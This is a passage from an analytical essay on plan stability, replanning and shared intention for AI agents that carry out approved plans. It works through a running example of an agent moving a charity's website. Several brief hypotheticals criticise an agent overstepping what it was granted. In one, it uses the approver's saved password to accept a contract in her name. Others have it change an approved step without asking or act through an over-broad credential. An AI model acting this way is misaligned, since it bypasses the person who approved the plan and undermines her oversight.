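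Their override compares only points. The agent reconsiders its choice if a new hole is worth more than the current one by more than a threshold, which the experimenter sets. With a threshold of 5, an agent heading for a 6-point hole ignores a 10-point hole but reconsiders for a 12-point one. A lower threshold makes the agent reconsider more often, and a threshold of minus infinity makes it deliberate about every new hole.

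This works in the Tileworld because the agent knows every hole's score without effort, and the score is most of what matters. A host has a price, a speed and a reputation, and moving to it takes some effort. An override that compared how desirable each option is overall would take about as much effort as the deliberation it is supposed to save, because deliberation consists largely of working that out.

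Cariani also rejects a family of proposals in which the agent estimates whether deliberating would be worthwhile. In one Tileworld version, the agent compares its distance from its chosen hole with its average distance from the rest of the board divided by the number of new holes. He calls this choice of quantities somewhat arbitrary, since the values of the holes and the distance to the new ones also matter.

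His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants, the factors behind an option's desirability that the agent can know at little or no cost. Each determinant has its own threshold. An incompatible option gets through if it beats the current choice on at least one determinant by more than that determinant's threshold:

determinant(alternative) − determinant(current choice) > threshold for that determinant

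The alternative must also answer a question that the plan has already settled, such as which company will host the site. If the price threshold is £50, the agent considers a host that is £60 cheaper and weighs the saving against the work of copying the records again. It does not consider a host that is £30 cheaper.

The rule can miss a host that is much better overall because its small advantages in price, speed, storage and support each fall short of their thresholds. Cariani notices a similar case in the Tileworld, where a nearby hole worth one point would bring the agent exactly to its target score. His remedy is to make reaching the target a determinant too. That works if somebody foresees the combination, but each added determinant gives the agent more to check.

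Cariani allows that an agent might deliberate without a list of determinants, and instead keep a rough model of its own preferences and use that for the override. This may suit language-model agents, since nobody writes out their preferences as a list of weighted factors. But he hasn't tested the proposal, and he sees some urgency in comparing it with its rivals in simulations.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

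*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld in which agents reconsidered their plans according to a clock instead of an override. The cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, the bold agent (which Cariani would prefer to call stubborn) only after it had finished with its current hole, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents scored better when the grid changed slowly because they wasted no time deliberating, but cautious agents did best when it changed very quickly.

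Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that the original Tileworld gave agents very little to deliberate about, which made it hard to study the trade-offs of extra deliberation. In the new version, agents had to refuel and build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and they earned more points for tiles whose shapes matched the hole. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

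Agents that committed more strongly to their plans tended to score better. The gap between the most and least committed agents was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest, and it was largest at moderate rates. In a slow world the agent has time to reconsider, so filtering saves it little. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating does more harm, but so does passing over a good opportunity, because the agent will complete fewer of its tasks anyway. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

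Pollack describes these results as a replication and extension of Kinny and Georgeff's, though in her experiments commitment never made an agent worse, even at high speed. This may be because her filtering strategy lets sufficiently important options trigger an override, whereas an agent that ignores everything until it finishes will ignore even a hole worth ten times its current one. Cariani argues on similar grounds that a rule based on what has changed should beat one based only on the number of ticks elapsed.

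The experiments support Bratman's claim that commitment can benefit an agent that thinks slowly relative to how fast its surroundings change. They don't test coordination, because the agent is alone on the grid and no one else has made plans that depend on its own.

### The case for replanning freely

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave the best-known account of plans as something weaker than commitments. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that a plan is a resource people draw on as they respond to their circumstances, and that it does not control what they do. In her example, a canoeist above a set of rapids plans to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut hard to the right. Once she is in the water, she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The purpose of the plan is to put her in a good position to use that skill.

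Much of this is compatible with Bratman, who also expects people to leave the details until later. He and Suchman differ over what the canoeist should do when the water pushes the canoe towards the right of the rocks. On Suchman's account, she has no reason to fight her way back to the left merely because she planned to go that way. That seems right for a canoeist on her own. If a friend is waiting on the left bank with a rope, the friend gives her a reason to get there.

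"Replanning: a New Perspective" (2005), a short paper by William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati, appeared in the poster session of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. According to Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), it argues informally that the usual reasons for preserving a plan's structure come down to the presence of other agents. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, which Cushing and Kambhampati later wrote with Talamadupula, Smith and others, describes replanning between agents in terms of the commitments the agents have made to one another.

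Bratman gives several reasons for stability, and Cushing and Kambhampati in effect keep only the social one. If they are right, an agent whose plan nobody else knows about should drop it as soon as it finds a better one, provided that finding one takes no resources.

### Tewari's threshold

Tewari turns the argument into a formula in a preprint. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, but the central result is short enough to derive from scratch.

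Suppose something breaks a plan partway through. The agent can repair the plan, keeping what still works, or replan from the beginning. Let *V* be the value of finishing the best plan that is still available. Replanning costs *p* to work out and changes *m* steps. Repairing costs *r* to work out, changes *k* steps, and gives a result worth *L* less than the best plan. Each changed step costs the people who were relying on the plan an amount *s*, which Tewari calls the stability price. Then:

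- replanning is worth *V* − *p* − *sm*
- repairing is worth *V* − *L* − *r* − *sk*

Repairing is at least as good when *s*(*m* − *k*) ≥ *L* + *r* − *p*. If the fresh plan changes more steps than the repair does, dividing by the difference gives

*s* ≥ (*L* + *r* − *p*) / (*m* − *k*)

which is Tewari's threshold. The value *V* cancels, so the importance of the task doesn't affect the choice between repairing and replanning, as long as the task is still worth finishing.

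Now suppose that replanning is free and changes four steps, while a repair changes one. The repair gives a result worth 4 units less and costs 2 units to work out, so it loses 6 in total. The threshold is 6 / (4 − 1) = 2. If finishing the best plan is worth 20 units, the two options compare like this:

| Cost to others of each changed step | Value of repairing | Value of replanning |
|---|---|---|
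| 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |

Repair is better only when each changed step burdens other people by more than 2 units. If the changes burden nobody, the fresh plan is better by 6 units. The formula confirms Cushing and Kambhampati's argument in the special case where replanning has no penalty. If replanning has a penalty of 7 units instead, the numerator is negative, and repair is better even when nobody else is involved.

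How much of a plan a failure damages depends on how the steps are connected. In a plan of five steps where each depends on the one before, a failure in step one means revisiting all five, while a failure in step five means revisiting only that step. If every step is equally likely to fail, the agent revisits (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3 steps on average. The charity's plan is nearly like this, but if the staff can hear about the move at any time, the last step doesn't depend on the others and the average falls to 2.2. These figures are upper limits, because the later steps may not need to change if the agent can get the same result another way. For example, if the tool for copying the records fails, the agent may be able to download them by hand.

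In general, Tewari would have the agent patch its plan when a failure affects few steps and start over when it affects many. If even a new plan would cost more than it is worth, the agent should give up the goal, for example by handing the problem back to a person. Finding out how deep the damage goes also takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the choice. Cariani constrains the override for the same reason.

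The model also has an awkward implication for approval. Suppose the agent needs the approver's consent for any change to the plan, and each request takes her five minutes however large the change is. Those five minutes reduce the value of repairing and of replanning equally, so they give the agent a reason to keep the current plan but no reason to prefer a small change to a new plan. Only a burden that grows with the number of changes, such as the time she needs to read them, gives it a reason to prefer the small change.

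When disruptions recur, costs like these can make it best to keep executing a plan the agent would not choose if it were starting again. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with, as repeated fixes do to software. Under that assumption, an agent may patch a plan several times and eventually rebuild it.

Tewari's numerical checks on the model found no violations of these results, but they show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Tewari supports one assumption, that a repair changes fewer steps than a fresh plan, with published evidence, including a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents in which repairs preserved 86–92% of an itinerary and full replanning preserved 57–65%. Tewari also assumes that language models will make replanning nearly free, but does not measure this.

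### What cheap deliberation leaves of the case for stability

A current language model can write a new five-step plan for the charity quickly and cheaply, in seconds. Pollack and Ringuette accepted that an agent may not need a separate filter if deliberation is extremely simple. If Bratman's argument were only about saving thought, most of it would not apply to an agent that uses such a model.

Deliberating about a plan involves more than writing it, however. To judge whether the cheaper host is better, the agent has to find out whether the donation form runs on it, and that may mean opening an account and trying it. Cariani makes the broader point that deliberation takes few resources in narrow settings but not in open-ended ones. By Friday, changing hosts also means rebuilding pages the agent has already made, and a faster model doesn't make the new host's servers copy files any faster.

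Frequent reconsideration also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent is on the best plan and each time it reconsiders, it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that another plan is better. If the errors are independent, an agent that reconsiders 20 times has a 64% chance of leaving the best plan at least once. The errors may not be independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake or the same correct answer, but more reconsideration still tends to raise the risk. Bratman's rule that people must reconsider in obvious cases makes an exception for those with a special reason to distrust their judgment. An agent whose answer to the same question varies from one run to the next has such a reason.

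These points leave a weaker case for stability than the one Bratman made for people, and it will get weaker as models become cheaper and more reliable. But the approver's reliance on the plan is a reason for stability that doesn't depend on how much effort replanning takes. If she has arranged a volunteer for Sunday and told the trustees which company will hold the donor records, changing either causes problems however quickly the agent can replan.

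But reliance protects only the parts of the plan that the approver knows about and has built on. The agent chose the software for the rebuild after approval, and if the approver never saw that choice, she can't have arranged anything around it. The agent may have its own reasons to keep the software, but her reliance doesn't stop it from replanning. Even among the five approved steps, some changes are much more disruptive than others. Moving the switch to Sunday alters one step but may upset several people. Applying the same penalty to every changed step, as Tewari's model does, would miss this difference, and Tewari describes the penalty as a simplification that covers coordination, oversight and commitment together.

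The agent also can't see most of these harms. It doesn't know about the volunteer unless someone tells it. An agent that estimates reliance case by case will therefore tend to underestimate it, because it leaves out the arrangements it hasn't heard of. Bratman's lunch example suggests another problem with deciding case by case. Suppose the agent moves the switch only when it is confident that nobody minds, and it is right nearly every time. The approver still learns that a switch planned for Saturday might happen on Sunday, and she stops booking volunteers based on the agent's plans. The benefit she loses comes from the agent's general policy, so estimating the harm from each change will miss it. This is a reason to adopt something closer to McClennen's rule for the parts of a plan that the approver has seen.

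However, other people's reliance on a plan doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid reconsidering it. Bratman's argument from limited time does count against reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time. The approver loses nothing if the agent compares hosts on Wednesday and stays with the one she approved, but she does lose something if it changes hosts without telling her. She may even want the comparison, because a host that is £60 cheaper could be worth a phone call to the volunteer. So when deliberation takes little time, most of the case for stability is a reason not to revise the plan, rather than a reason not to reconsider it. The agent may be free to reconsider the host as often as it likes and still have good reason not to change it on its own.

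### What has to change once a plan is reopened

When an agent revises its plan, it has to decide what to do with the work it has finished. Cariani gives the example of someone who drops a trip to a Broadway musical for a concert near home, and then has to cancel the train and the hotel in New York. Starting over wastes work that is still useful, but reusing everything risks building on work that no longer fits the new plan.

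Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, studies the choice between keeping and revising a plan for agents that use tools. In these experiments the user changes the request partway through, so the agent isn't replanning on its own initiative, but it still has to decide whether to keep, patch or discard each finished result. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a hotel has searched, filtered by location and filtered by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results stay valid. If she no longer wants anything fancy, the agent drops the rating filter and adjusts the next step to work from the longer list. If she would rather be near the airport, the location filter and everything after it are out of date.

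An agent that judges each step separately can easily get the airport case wrong. The user hasn't changed her mind about ratings, so the agent may keep the results of the rating filter, even though they came from a list of hotels in the wrong part of town. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement can always avoid both reusing stale work and redoing valid work. The proof constructs two situations in which the step's requirement is the same but its input is valid in one and stale in the other, so the rule makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one.

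The proposed remedy is to ask the language model only what kind of change the user has made, then have an ordinary program use a record of the dependencies between steps to work out which results the change affects. On 1,080 travel-planning cases, an agent that ignored the change and finished the old plan was wrong every time, and one that reused all its results was wrong in a third of cases. Correctly separating the results that could be reused from those that couldn't cut the average cost by 43% compared with starting again. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the steps one at a time, it reused no outdated results but achieved only 44% of the possible saving. When it was asked only what kind of change the user had made, it achieved 90% on reworded requests.

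The difference was greater on 188 artificial cases built with tangled dependencies. Working step by step, GPT-4o captured 28% of the saving and reused 30 stale results. With the single question, GPT-4o and two other models captured all of the saving and reused no stale results. On another benchmark, where the finished results were items on a checklist, the step-by-step method did almost as well as possible, with one stale result in 150 cases. So the choice of method matters most when steps build on each other, as the charity's do. All three models are now old, and Chowdhury generated the changes from templates or by rewording them, and collected none from real users.

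In another test, the agent kept its finished work after the change. When it also kept its full message history, it completed 11% of tasks, no better than when it started again. When it received a fresh summary of what was done and what remained, it completed 52%. The test covered one model and 120 runs, and it doesn't establish a cause. But a language-model agent's old plan is part of the text it works from, so it may also have to remove or replace that text when it adopts a new plan.

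Moving the charity to the cheaper host on Wednesday would make the copy of the donor records stale, because it would be in the wrong place. The agent could keep the text of any pages it had written and patch their settings for the new server. It would learn little about the second server from a test of the first. It could still make the switch on Saturday if there were time to repeat the work.

Chowdhury's method assumes that the agent has recorded every dependency and that discarding a result gets rid of it. But some results remain after the agent stops using them. The charity has paid for a server, and the first host holds a copy of its donors' details. The revised plan needs a step to delete that copy, and none of the five steps the approver accepted on Monday covers it.

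## The approved plan as an intention shared by approver and agent

In the 1988 design, an agent checks its options against its own plans, but the approver has plans too, such as a volunteer she has booked for Sunday and an email to donors she has scheduled for Saturday evening. On the shared-intention view, approval turns the five steps into a plan she and the agent share, so the agent must fill it in with sub-plans that fit her plans as well as its own.

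The case for this view starts with how the two depend on each other after Monday. The agent copies records and rebuilds pages, but it can't finish without the approver, who controls the bank card and the charity's web address. She asked for help because she can't move the site alone. Both would count the move as a failure if the site didn't work on Sunday. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* treats a common standard of success as part of acting together. It contrasts this with a case from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers walking alongside each other on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to avoid collisions but are not taking a walk together. An agent that treated the approver like one of these strangers would predict what she would do and work around it. An agent that shared the intention with her would also help her do her part.

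### Bratman's conditions applied to the website

Bratman builds shared intention out of the intentions of individuals, without supposing that a group has a mind of its own. On his account, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention, so that their intentions interlock.
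3. Each intends that it happen through sub-plans that mesh, with each of them responding to the other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. Both of them are in a position to know all this.

Here, "travel together" applies even to two people who simply take the same plane. If the phrase already implied a shared intention, the conditions would assume what they are meant to explain. Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient, so two people who don't meet one of them may still share an intention in some other way.

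The approver meets the first condition if she would act to keep the move going. For example, if the agent reported on Thursday that the old host had locked it out, she would look for the password. Whether a language-model agent has intentions at all depends on how it behaves, so we will assume for now that its plan works as an intention would.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a difficulty for this condition. Forming an intention settles a question, but neither party can settle what both will do while the other still has a say. Bratman answers that a person can intend a joint action if she can count on the other to go along, partly because of her own intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* compares this to planning an afternoon of sunbathing when the forecast is good. Velleman instead proposed that each party's intention is conditional on the other's, and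 critics worry that two conditional intentions may settle nothing. That worry is smaller for approved plans because the two sides take turns. The agent proposes to act if the approver accepts, and once she approves, neither is waiting for the other to decide.

The second condition rules out getting the result by bypassing the other person. Bratman's example is a traveller who gets his companion to Boston by throwing him into the trunk. The charity's agent would break this condition if it found the approver's saved password and used it to accept the new host's contract in her name. This would move the site, as she wants, but it would bypass her decision.

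The fourth condition fits the agent better than the approver. If she cancels the move on Wednesday, an agent that shares the intention stops, however much work it has finished. If the agent gives up, she will probably hire a web designer. She then no longer intends that she and the agent move the site, but she still intends that the site be moved. Bratman allows several grounds for this interdependence. Two travellers may each find the trip pointless alone, may need each other's help, or may have exchanged promises. The approver needs help, but not from this agent in particular.

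Mutual responsiveness is the hardest requirement for an approved plan to meet. The agent reads every message the approver sends, but she may not send any between Monday and Sunday. Bratman calls a similar arrangement "prepackaged cooperation". *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) explains the term with two singers who plan a duet together and then come in at the agreed times by looking at their watches. They share the planning but not the singing. An approver who discusses the plan on Monday and then turns to other work cooperates in much the same way. But the singers have settled when each of them comes in. The charity's plan leaves open the server, the test and the hour of the switch, so the agent is still planning after the approver has stopped responding.

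### What meshing adds to the agent's own consistency

Two people's sub-plans mesh if both could be carried out together. They can differ, but they don't mesh if one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it all purple. People's actions can fit together even when their sub-plans don't mesh. In Shapiro's example, one cook plans to deglaze a pan with water, and the other secretly replaces the water with wine. Both help make the dinner, but the first cook never planned to use wine.

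The clash between the agent's nine o'clock switch and the approver's nine o'clock email arises without any secrecy. An intention to mesh changes what the norms of consistency and means-end coherence require of the agent:

1. The agent intends that it and the approver move the site by way of sub-plans that mesh.
2. It can't be confident of this without knowing what she has planned for Saturday night.
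3. Means-end coherence therefore requires it to find out in time, for example by asking her.
4. Once it knows about the email, a switch at nine conflicts with something the agent itself intends, so the filter drops that option.

Bratman's account of shared intention adds no new norm of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it relies on a "bridge intention", which extends the norms on one's own plans to cover the other person's plans. Abraham Roth agrees that people who act together must treat each other's plans as constraints, but doubts that the constraint comes from such an intention. Bratman's version is easier to apply to a machine because it gives a designer something specific to add, namely the bridge intention.

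The agent's choice of nine o'clock cannot mesh with any sub-plan for the switch that the approver could consistently adopt, because she plans to send donors to the site then. This is true even if the donation drive, which she may have scheduled months ago, isn't a sub-plan for moving the site. Bratman's condition covers only the sub-plans through which the approver and agent carry out their joint activity, but she has to keep those sub-plans consistent with her other plans, so she couldn't have chosen nine herself.

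Bratman requires each party to intend that their sub-plans mesh, but as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he doesn't explicitly require that the sub-plans actually mesh. If the agent asks whether anything else is happening on Saturday night and the approver forgets about the email, the clash doesn't show that the agent lacked this intention. If the agent never asks, although asking would take one message, it probably lacked the intention. The approver is partly responsible too, because she knew about the email when she approved a switch on Saturday night.

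Two sides' plans can mesh even when their reasons for them differ. In the Encyclopedia's example, rival parties pass a law together, each for reasons the other rejects. Similarly, an approver and an agent can share a plan even though the approver may want a lower bill and the agent is only following her request.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert thinks Bratman's conditions leave out what the parties owe each other. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him in a way that a passer-by is not. Gilbert concludes that each is obligated to the other to do what walking together requires.

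She explains the obligation by what she calls a joint commitment, which exists once each person has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other and both know it. People can drop their own intentions whenever they change their minds, but neither party can cancel or change a joint commitment alone, because they created it together. Accepting a proposal is a simple way to create such a commitment, so approving a plan looks like a textbook case.

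On this account, the agent can't move the switch from Saturday to Sunday without the approver's agreement, even if nobody has arranged anything around Saturday. She doesn't need to show that the change harms her. The agent can change its choice of software for the rebuild, because they never settled that.

The same rule would stop the approver from cancelling the move without the agent's agreement, which is absurd. Gilbert allows exceptions when the parties have a background understanding that one of them can stop at will. Products that let the user interrupt the agent at any time create such an understanding, under which the user can stop without the agent's agreement but the agent can't stop without the user's.

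Bratman replies that obligations usually come with shared intentions but do not constitute them. His possible counterexamples include two people who walk together only for a moment, two who torture someone together, and a pair in which one coerced or deceived the other into taking part. He also imagines two readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who share an intention but insist that neither has any obligations. His positive argument uses the example of a string quartet. Each player intends that they play the piece through parts that mesh, and listens and adjusts accordingly. These intentions and the players' skill explain how they stay together, without appeal to obligations. Where people do have obligations, Bratman traces them to sources such as assurances, or reliance that one party deliberately encouraged.

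In reply to the hard cases, Gilbert holds that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones, so two criminals can owe each other their parts in a crime that neither ought to commit. She adds that two people who insist they have no obligations may have made a side agreement to act as though they had none.

According to the Encyclopedia, many philosophers find the rule against one party withdrawing on its own too strong. Roth would let one party sometimes revise a commitment when circumstances change, and the others should then go along unless they think that party has made a mistake. On those terms, if the agent learned on Friday that the new host would be down on Saturday night, it could move the switch to Sunday. The approver would have to accept the change unless the approver thought the agent had, for example, misread the maintenance notice.

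For most approved plans, Gilbert and Bratman both give the approver grounds to complain about a change she didn't agree to. Anthropic's promise that the older Claude panel will not depart from a plan without asking is an assurance, and booking a volunteer for Sunday is reliance. Their disagreement matters when there is neither an assurance nor reliance. If the agent then moves the switch, Gilbert would still say that it owed the approver the Saturday switch. Bratman could call the agent irrational if it knowingly worked against an intention it still shared, but he would need a further moral premise to say that it wronged her. His weaker claim is an advantage here because it is doubtful that a program can owe anyone anything.

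### SharedPlans

Computer scientists needed a version of this idea precise enough to guide the design of agents. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had proposed one in 1990, called SharedPlans, to model collaboration in dialogue. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended SharedPlans to groups that know only part of how they will do something. Grosz and Kraus meant their definitions as a specification for designers, not as a program to run directly.

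In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Under the definitions, each of them has two kinds of intention. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also intends that Dan succeed with the lasagna. She can't carry out his part, but this intention gives her reason to stay out of his way, help him, and tell him things he needs to know.

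Grosz and Kraus say that a group has a shared plan if it has either a complete one or a partial one together with a complete shared plan for filling in the rest. On Monday the charity's plan is partial, so under this definition the approver and the agent also need a settled way to decide what it leaves open, and accepting the five steps doesn't give them one. They might agree, for example, that the agent will choose any tool that costs under £50 and ask the approver about everything else.

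The definitions also distinguish what each member must believe about a sub-plan. Kate and Dan both have to know how they will make the dessert, but only Kate has to know the recipe for the appetizer. For step one of the charity's plan, the difference looks like this:

- **The agent:** there is a particular method that the agent believes will copy the donor records, and it believes that it can carry this method out.
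- **The agent and the approver together:** they mutually believe that there is some method by which the agent can copy the records.

Mutual belief means that each of them believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The approver can have this belief without knowing the method, so sharing a plan doesn't entitle her to the details of every sub-plan. She can still limit the sub-plans, because Grosz and Kraus attach constraints to an action, such as a deadline or a ban on using a certain pan. The £200 cap is one such constraint.

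Their definitions cannot guarantee that everyone's plans will fit together. Suppose that Kate decides to use all the mushrooms in the kitchen for mushroom puffs, without knowing that Dan's lasagna recipe needs some. She intends that he succeed, but she can't see the conflict. The same problem arises in the donation drive with the roles reversed, because the agent doesn't know about the approver's plan. Grosz and Kraus consider two ways to detect every conflict. Each member could work out every way the others might act, or everyone could constantly share full details of their plans. They reject both as impractical and let designers decide how much members should share, expecting them to require more where a failure would be serious.

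One of their suggestions is that recipes might list the resources people could compete for. For a website, this would include the site itself, the web address and the bank card. The agent could then ask the approver who else needs the site on Saturday night, without asking about the rest of her weekend.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish collaboration from contracting out. If Kate has a mechanic change the oil as part of a larger service on her car, she has contracted out that step. The mechanic intends to change the oil, but he need not intend that the rest of the service go well. A hired agent that copies records and builds pages, but takes no interest in whether the charity's Saturday night goes well, looks more like the mechanic than like Dan.

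### Plans that some people make for others

Shapiro argues that Bratman's theory fits small groups of equals who are all committed to what they are doing, and that much of modern life is not like that. He first extends the theory to groups with authority. In his example, friends who had trouble coordinating on one voyage appoint one of themselves captain for the next. The captain still needs everyone's sub-plans to mesh, but she can make them mesh by giving orders. The crew intend to adopt her orders as their own sub-plans and to change any other sub-plans that conflict with them. The approver is in a similar position. If she tells the agent not to switch the address until eleven, it has to adopt that instruction and rearrange its other steps, without bargaining first.

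Next, Shapiro removes the commitment. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie to put on the new paint. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker doesn't mind, because he will be paid either way. So Baker never intended that they paint the house, but if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they will have painted it together intentionally. Shapiro infers that people can act together without sharing an intention.

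He proposes that they need a shared plan instead. Someone must have designed the plan at least partly so that the members could carry out the activity, and each member must accept it. The members must also follow their parts intentionally and resolve conflicts openly and peacefully. They must all know this, and the result must come about because of the plan and their following it. A member who accepts the plan commits herself to doing her part and letting the others do theirs. She doesn't have to know the whole plan, as long as she could find out the parts that affect her.

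This describes an approved plan better than Bratman's conditions do. The agent designed the five steps for itself and the approver, and she accepted the steps. Her part is small, but she has to provide the card and let the agent work, so she can't close the old hosting account on Tuesday while still accepting a plan to copy records from it on Wednesday. The agent has to record its choices where she could look them up, even if she never does.

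Shapiro also explains that members fill gaps in a shared plan with their own sub-plans, which are not shared until the others accept them and which the others may contest later. For example, Charlie may have accepted that Baker will scrape without having agreed to let him use the ladder for the next hour. So the agent does nothing wrong when it buys the £90 server, but the server doesn't become part of what the approver accepted on Monday, and she can object to it on Thursday without going back on her approval.

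The painters' case differs from the charity's in that Abel has done the planning, so Baker and Charlie don't need to care about the house. Shapiro holds that participants who are the main designers of an activity must intend the activity as a whole, because otherwise nothing would move them to finish planning it. In the website move, the agent designs nearly everything and the approver very little, so the agent is the one that has to be committed to the whole move. An agent with Baker's attitude would carry out the five steps as worded, and might switch the address to a site whose donation form didn't work, because nobody had told it to fix the form.

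### An approver who merely accepts

Some approvers do very little. Suppose the woman at the charity skims the five steps, clicks to approve, and doesn't think about the website again until Sunday. It seems strange to say that she and the agent share an intention.

Defenders of the shared-intention view can point out that people can have an intention without keeping it in mind. Bratman allows that the more complex parts of a shared intention may be only implicit, and may show up as dispositions, such as annoyance with oneself after getting in the other person's way. If the agent writes on Thursday to ask about Saturday night and the approver checks her calendar, she was probably disposed all along to make their plans mesh, whereas ignoring the message would suggest that she wasn't.

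Gilbert would require even less of the approver. She argues that two hikers can share an intention to reach the top of a hill even after each has privately decided to turn back halfway, as long as neither has told the other. If an agreement is enough, the approver's click might be too. But a joint commitment requires the approver to be ready to commit herself, as well as to express that readiness, and someone who clicks only to make the window go away expresses a readiness she doesn't have.

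The objection therefore succeeds against some approvals, which are closer to hiring a mechanic. It weakens the requirement that the agent's sub-plans fit the approver's less, because the four steps that led the agent to drop nine o'clock relied only on the agent's intention to mesh. An agent could intend to mesh its sub-plans with those of a person who never thinks about it, much as a considerate builder asks when the baby sleeps.

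Without a shared intention, though, we need another explanation of why the agent should have this intention to mesh. Its designer could build it in, or the approver could ask for it. The agent also can no longer count on the approver to answer a question on Thursday. This problem arises with GitHub's autopilot, since a user may accept a plan and walk away. An agent that expects no later reply has to ask about Saturday night on Monday, before the approver accepts the plan.

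## The approved plan as a set of permitted executions

On the permitted-executions view, the plan the approver accepts determines which ways of moving the website are acceptable, and the agent may use any of them. This suits an approver who accepts a plan and has no further involvement, because the view requires nothing more of her after Monday. It includes no claim about what she or the agent intends.

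### Refinement as narrowing a set

Take three of the charity's steps: copy the donor records, test the new site and switch the web address. Suppose the plan allows each once, in that order. In the plan's own terms, it allows exactly one execution, the sequence copy, test, switch. But the agent has no single action called "copy". It logs in to the old host, exports a file, uploads it and so on, and thousands of different sequences of these detailed actions amount to copying, testing and switching.

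Checking a sub-plan therefore takes a translation, which restates a detailed sequence of actions in the plan's own terms. Let *P* be the set of executions the approved plan allows, *R* the set of detailed executions a sub-plan could produce, and *T* the translation. The sub-plan is an allowed refinement if

*T*(*R*) ⊆ *P*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Every execution the sub-plan could produce, once translated, must already belong to the approved set. Here are three detailed executions:

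| What the agent does | In the plan's terms | In the approved set? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers the records between the hosts, checks every page, changes the address | copy, test, switch | Yes |
| Downloads the records, uploads them by hand, makes a trial donation, changes the address | copy, test, switch | Yes |
| Transfers the records, changes the address, checks every page | copy, switch, test | No |

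The condition covers everything a sub-plan could lead to, including what the agent thinks unlikely. Suppose the agent decides to test until 11 p.m. on Saturday and then switch whether or not the test has finished. This sub-plan could produce either "copy, test, switch" or "copy, switch". It fails the condition even if the agent is nearly certain that the test will finish by ten. It would pass if the agent planned to stop at eleven and ask.

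Refinement is also transitive. If every execution of a sub-plan is in the approved set, and every execution of a more detailed sub-plan is also an execution of the first, then every execution of the more detailed sub-plan is in the approved set. The agent can therefore fill in the plan in stages, checking each stage only against the one before it.

The set contains sequences rather than final results because the route can matter. Goldman (2009), in *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, recalls Davidson's example of running around a track three times. The runner ends up where she started, only more tired, and nobody would describe the run by that result alone. Similarly, a site that went live untested may look the same on Sunday as one that passed a full test, but the approver asked for the test.

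*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines the translation exactly, as a "refinement mapping" that pairs each high-level action with a detailed program that implements it, and each high-level condition with a detailed formula. For the charity, the mapping might pair "copy" with a choice between two transfer routines, and "the site works" with "every page loads and a trial donation goes through". If the two descriptions match step for step, the abstraction is sound. A person can then use the high-level description to work out which actions are possible and what their effects will be, and can rely on those conclusions when the agent carries out the details.

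An approver can reason about five steps and have her conclusions hold for thousands, but only for what the plan's terms express. If the translation includes only the word "copy", it will allow the free outside service, even though that service keeps the donor records.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, shows how a computer system can lose such details. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a credential that lets it send mail. The mail server finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang, too, state their requirement as a containment. Whatever the system's controls allow, restated in the terms of the approved policy, must be among the sequences of effects that the policy allows.

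They suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract", a list of the resources it may touch, the data it may send, who receives the data and what it changes. The free service's contract would show an outside company receiving the donor records. This helps only while the contract is accurate, so the check would miss it if the service started passing records to a third company without updating the contract.

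### Why doing nothing passes the test

An agent that accepts the task and then does nothing all week has not gone outside the approved set, because a sub-plan that produces no executions has an empty *R*, and the empty set is contained in every set.

A check that runs while the agent works has the same gap. On Tuesday the agent has only copied the records, and the check can't reject this sequence as incomplete, or the agent could never begin. The set must therefore include every beginning of an allowed sequence. In the small example, the set has four entries: nothing; copy; copy, test; and copy, test, switch. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, build their set of allowed sequences this way and explicitly include the empty one.

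Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. A single forbidden action breaks a safety requirement at a definite moment, and a check can block it. But blocking bad actions doesn't make an agent do anything useful, so the permitted-executions view needs a separate duty to finish. In the planning theory, the requirement of means-end coherence partly provides this duty.

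The duty to switch the address needs a deadline, such as 6 a.m. on Sunday, so that the approver can tell at that time whether the agent has failed. If the agent only had to switch it "eventually", the approver could not conclude on any particular day that it had failed.

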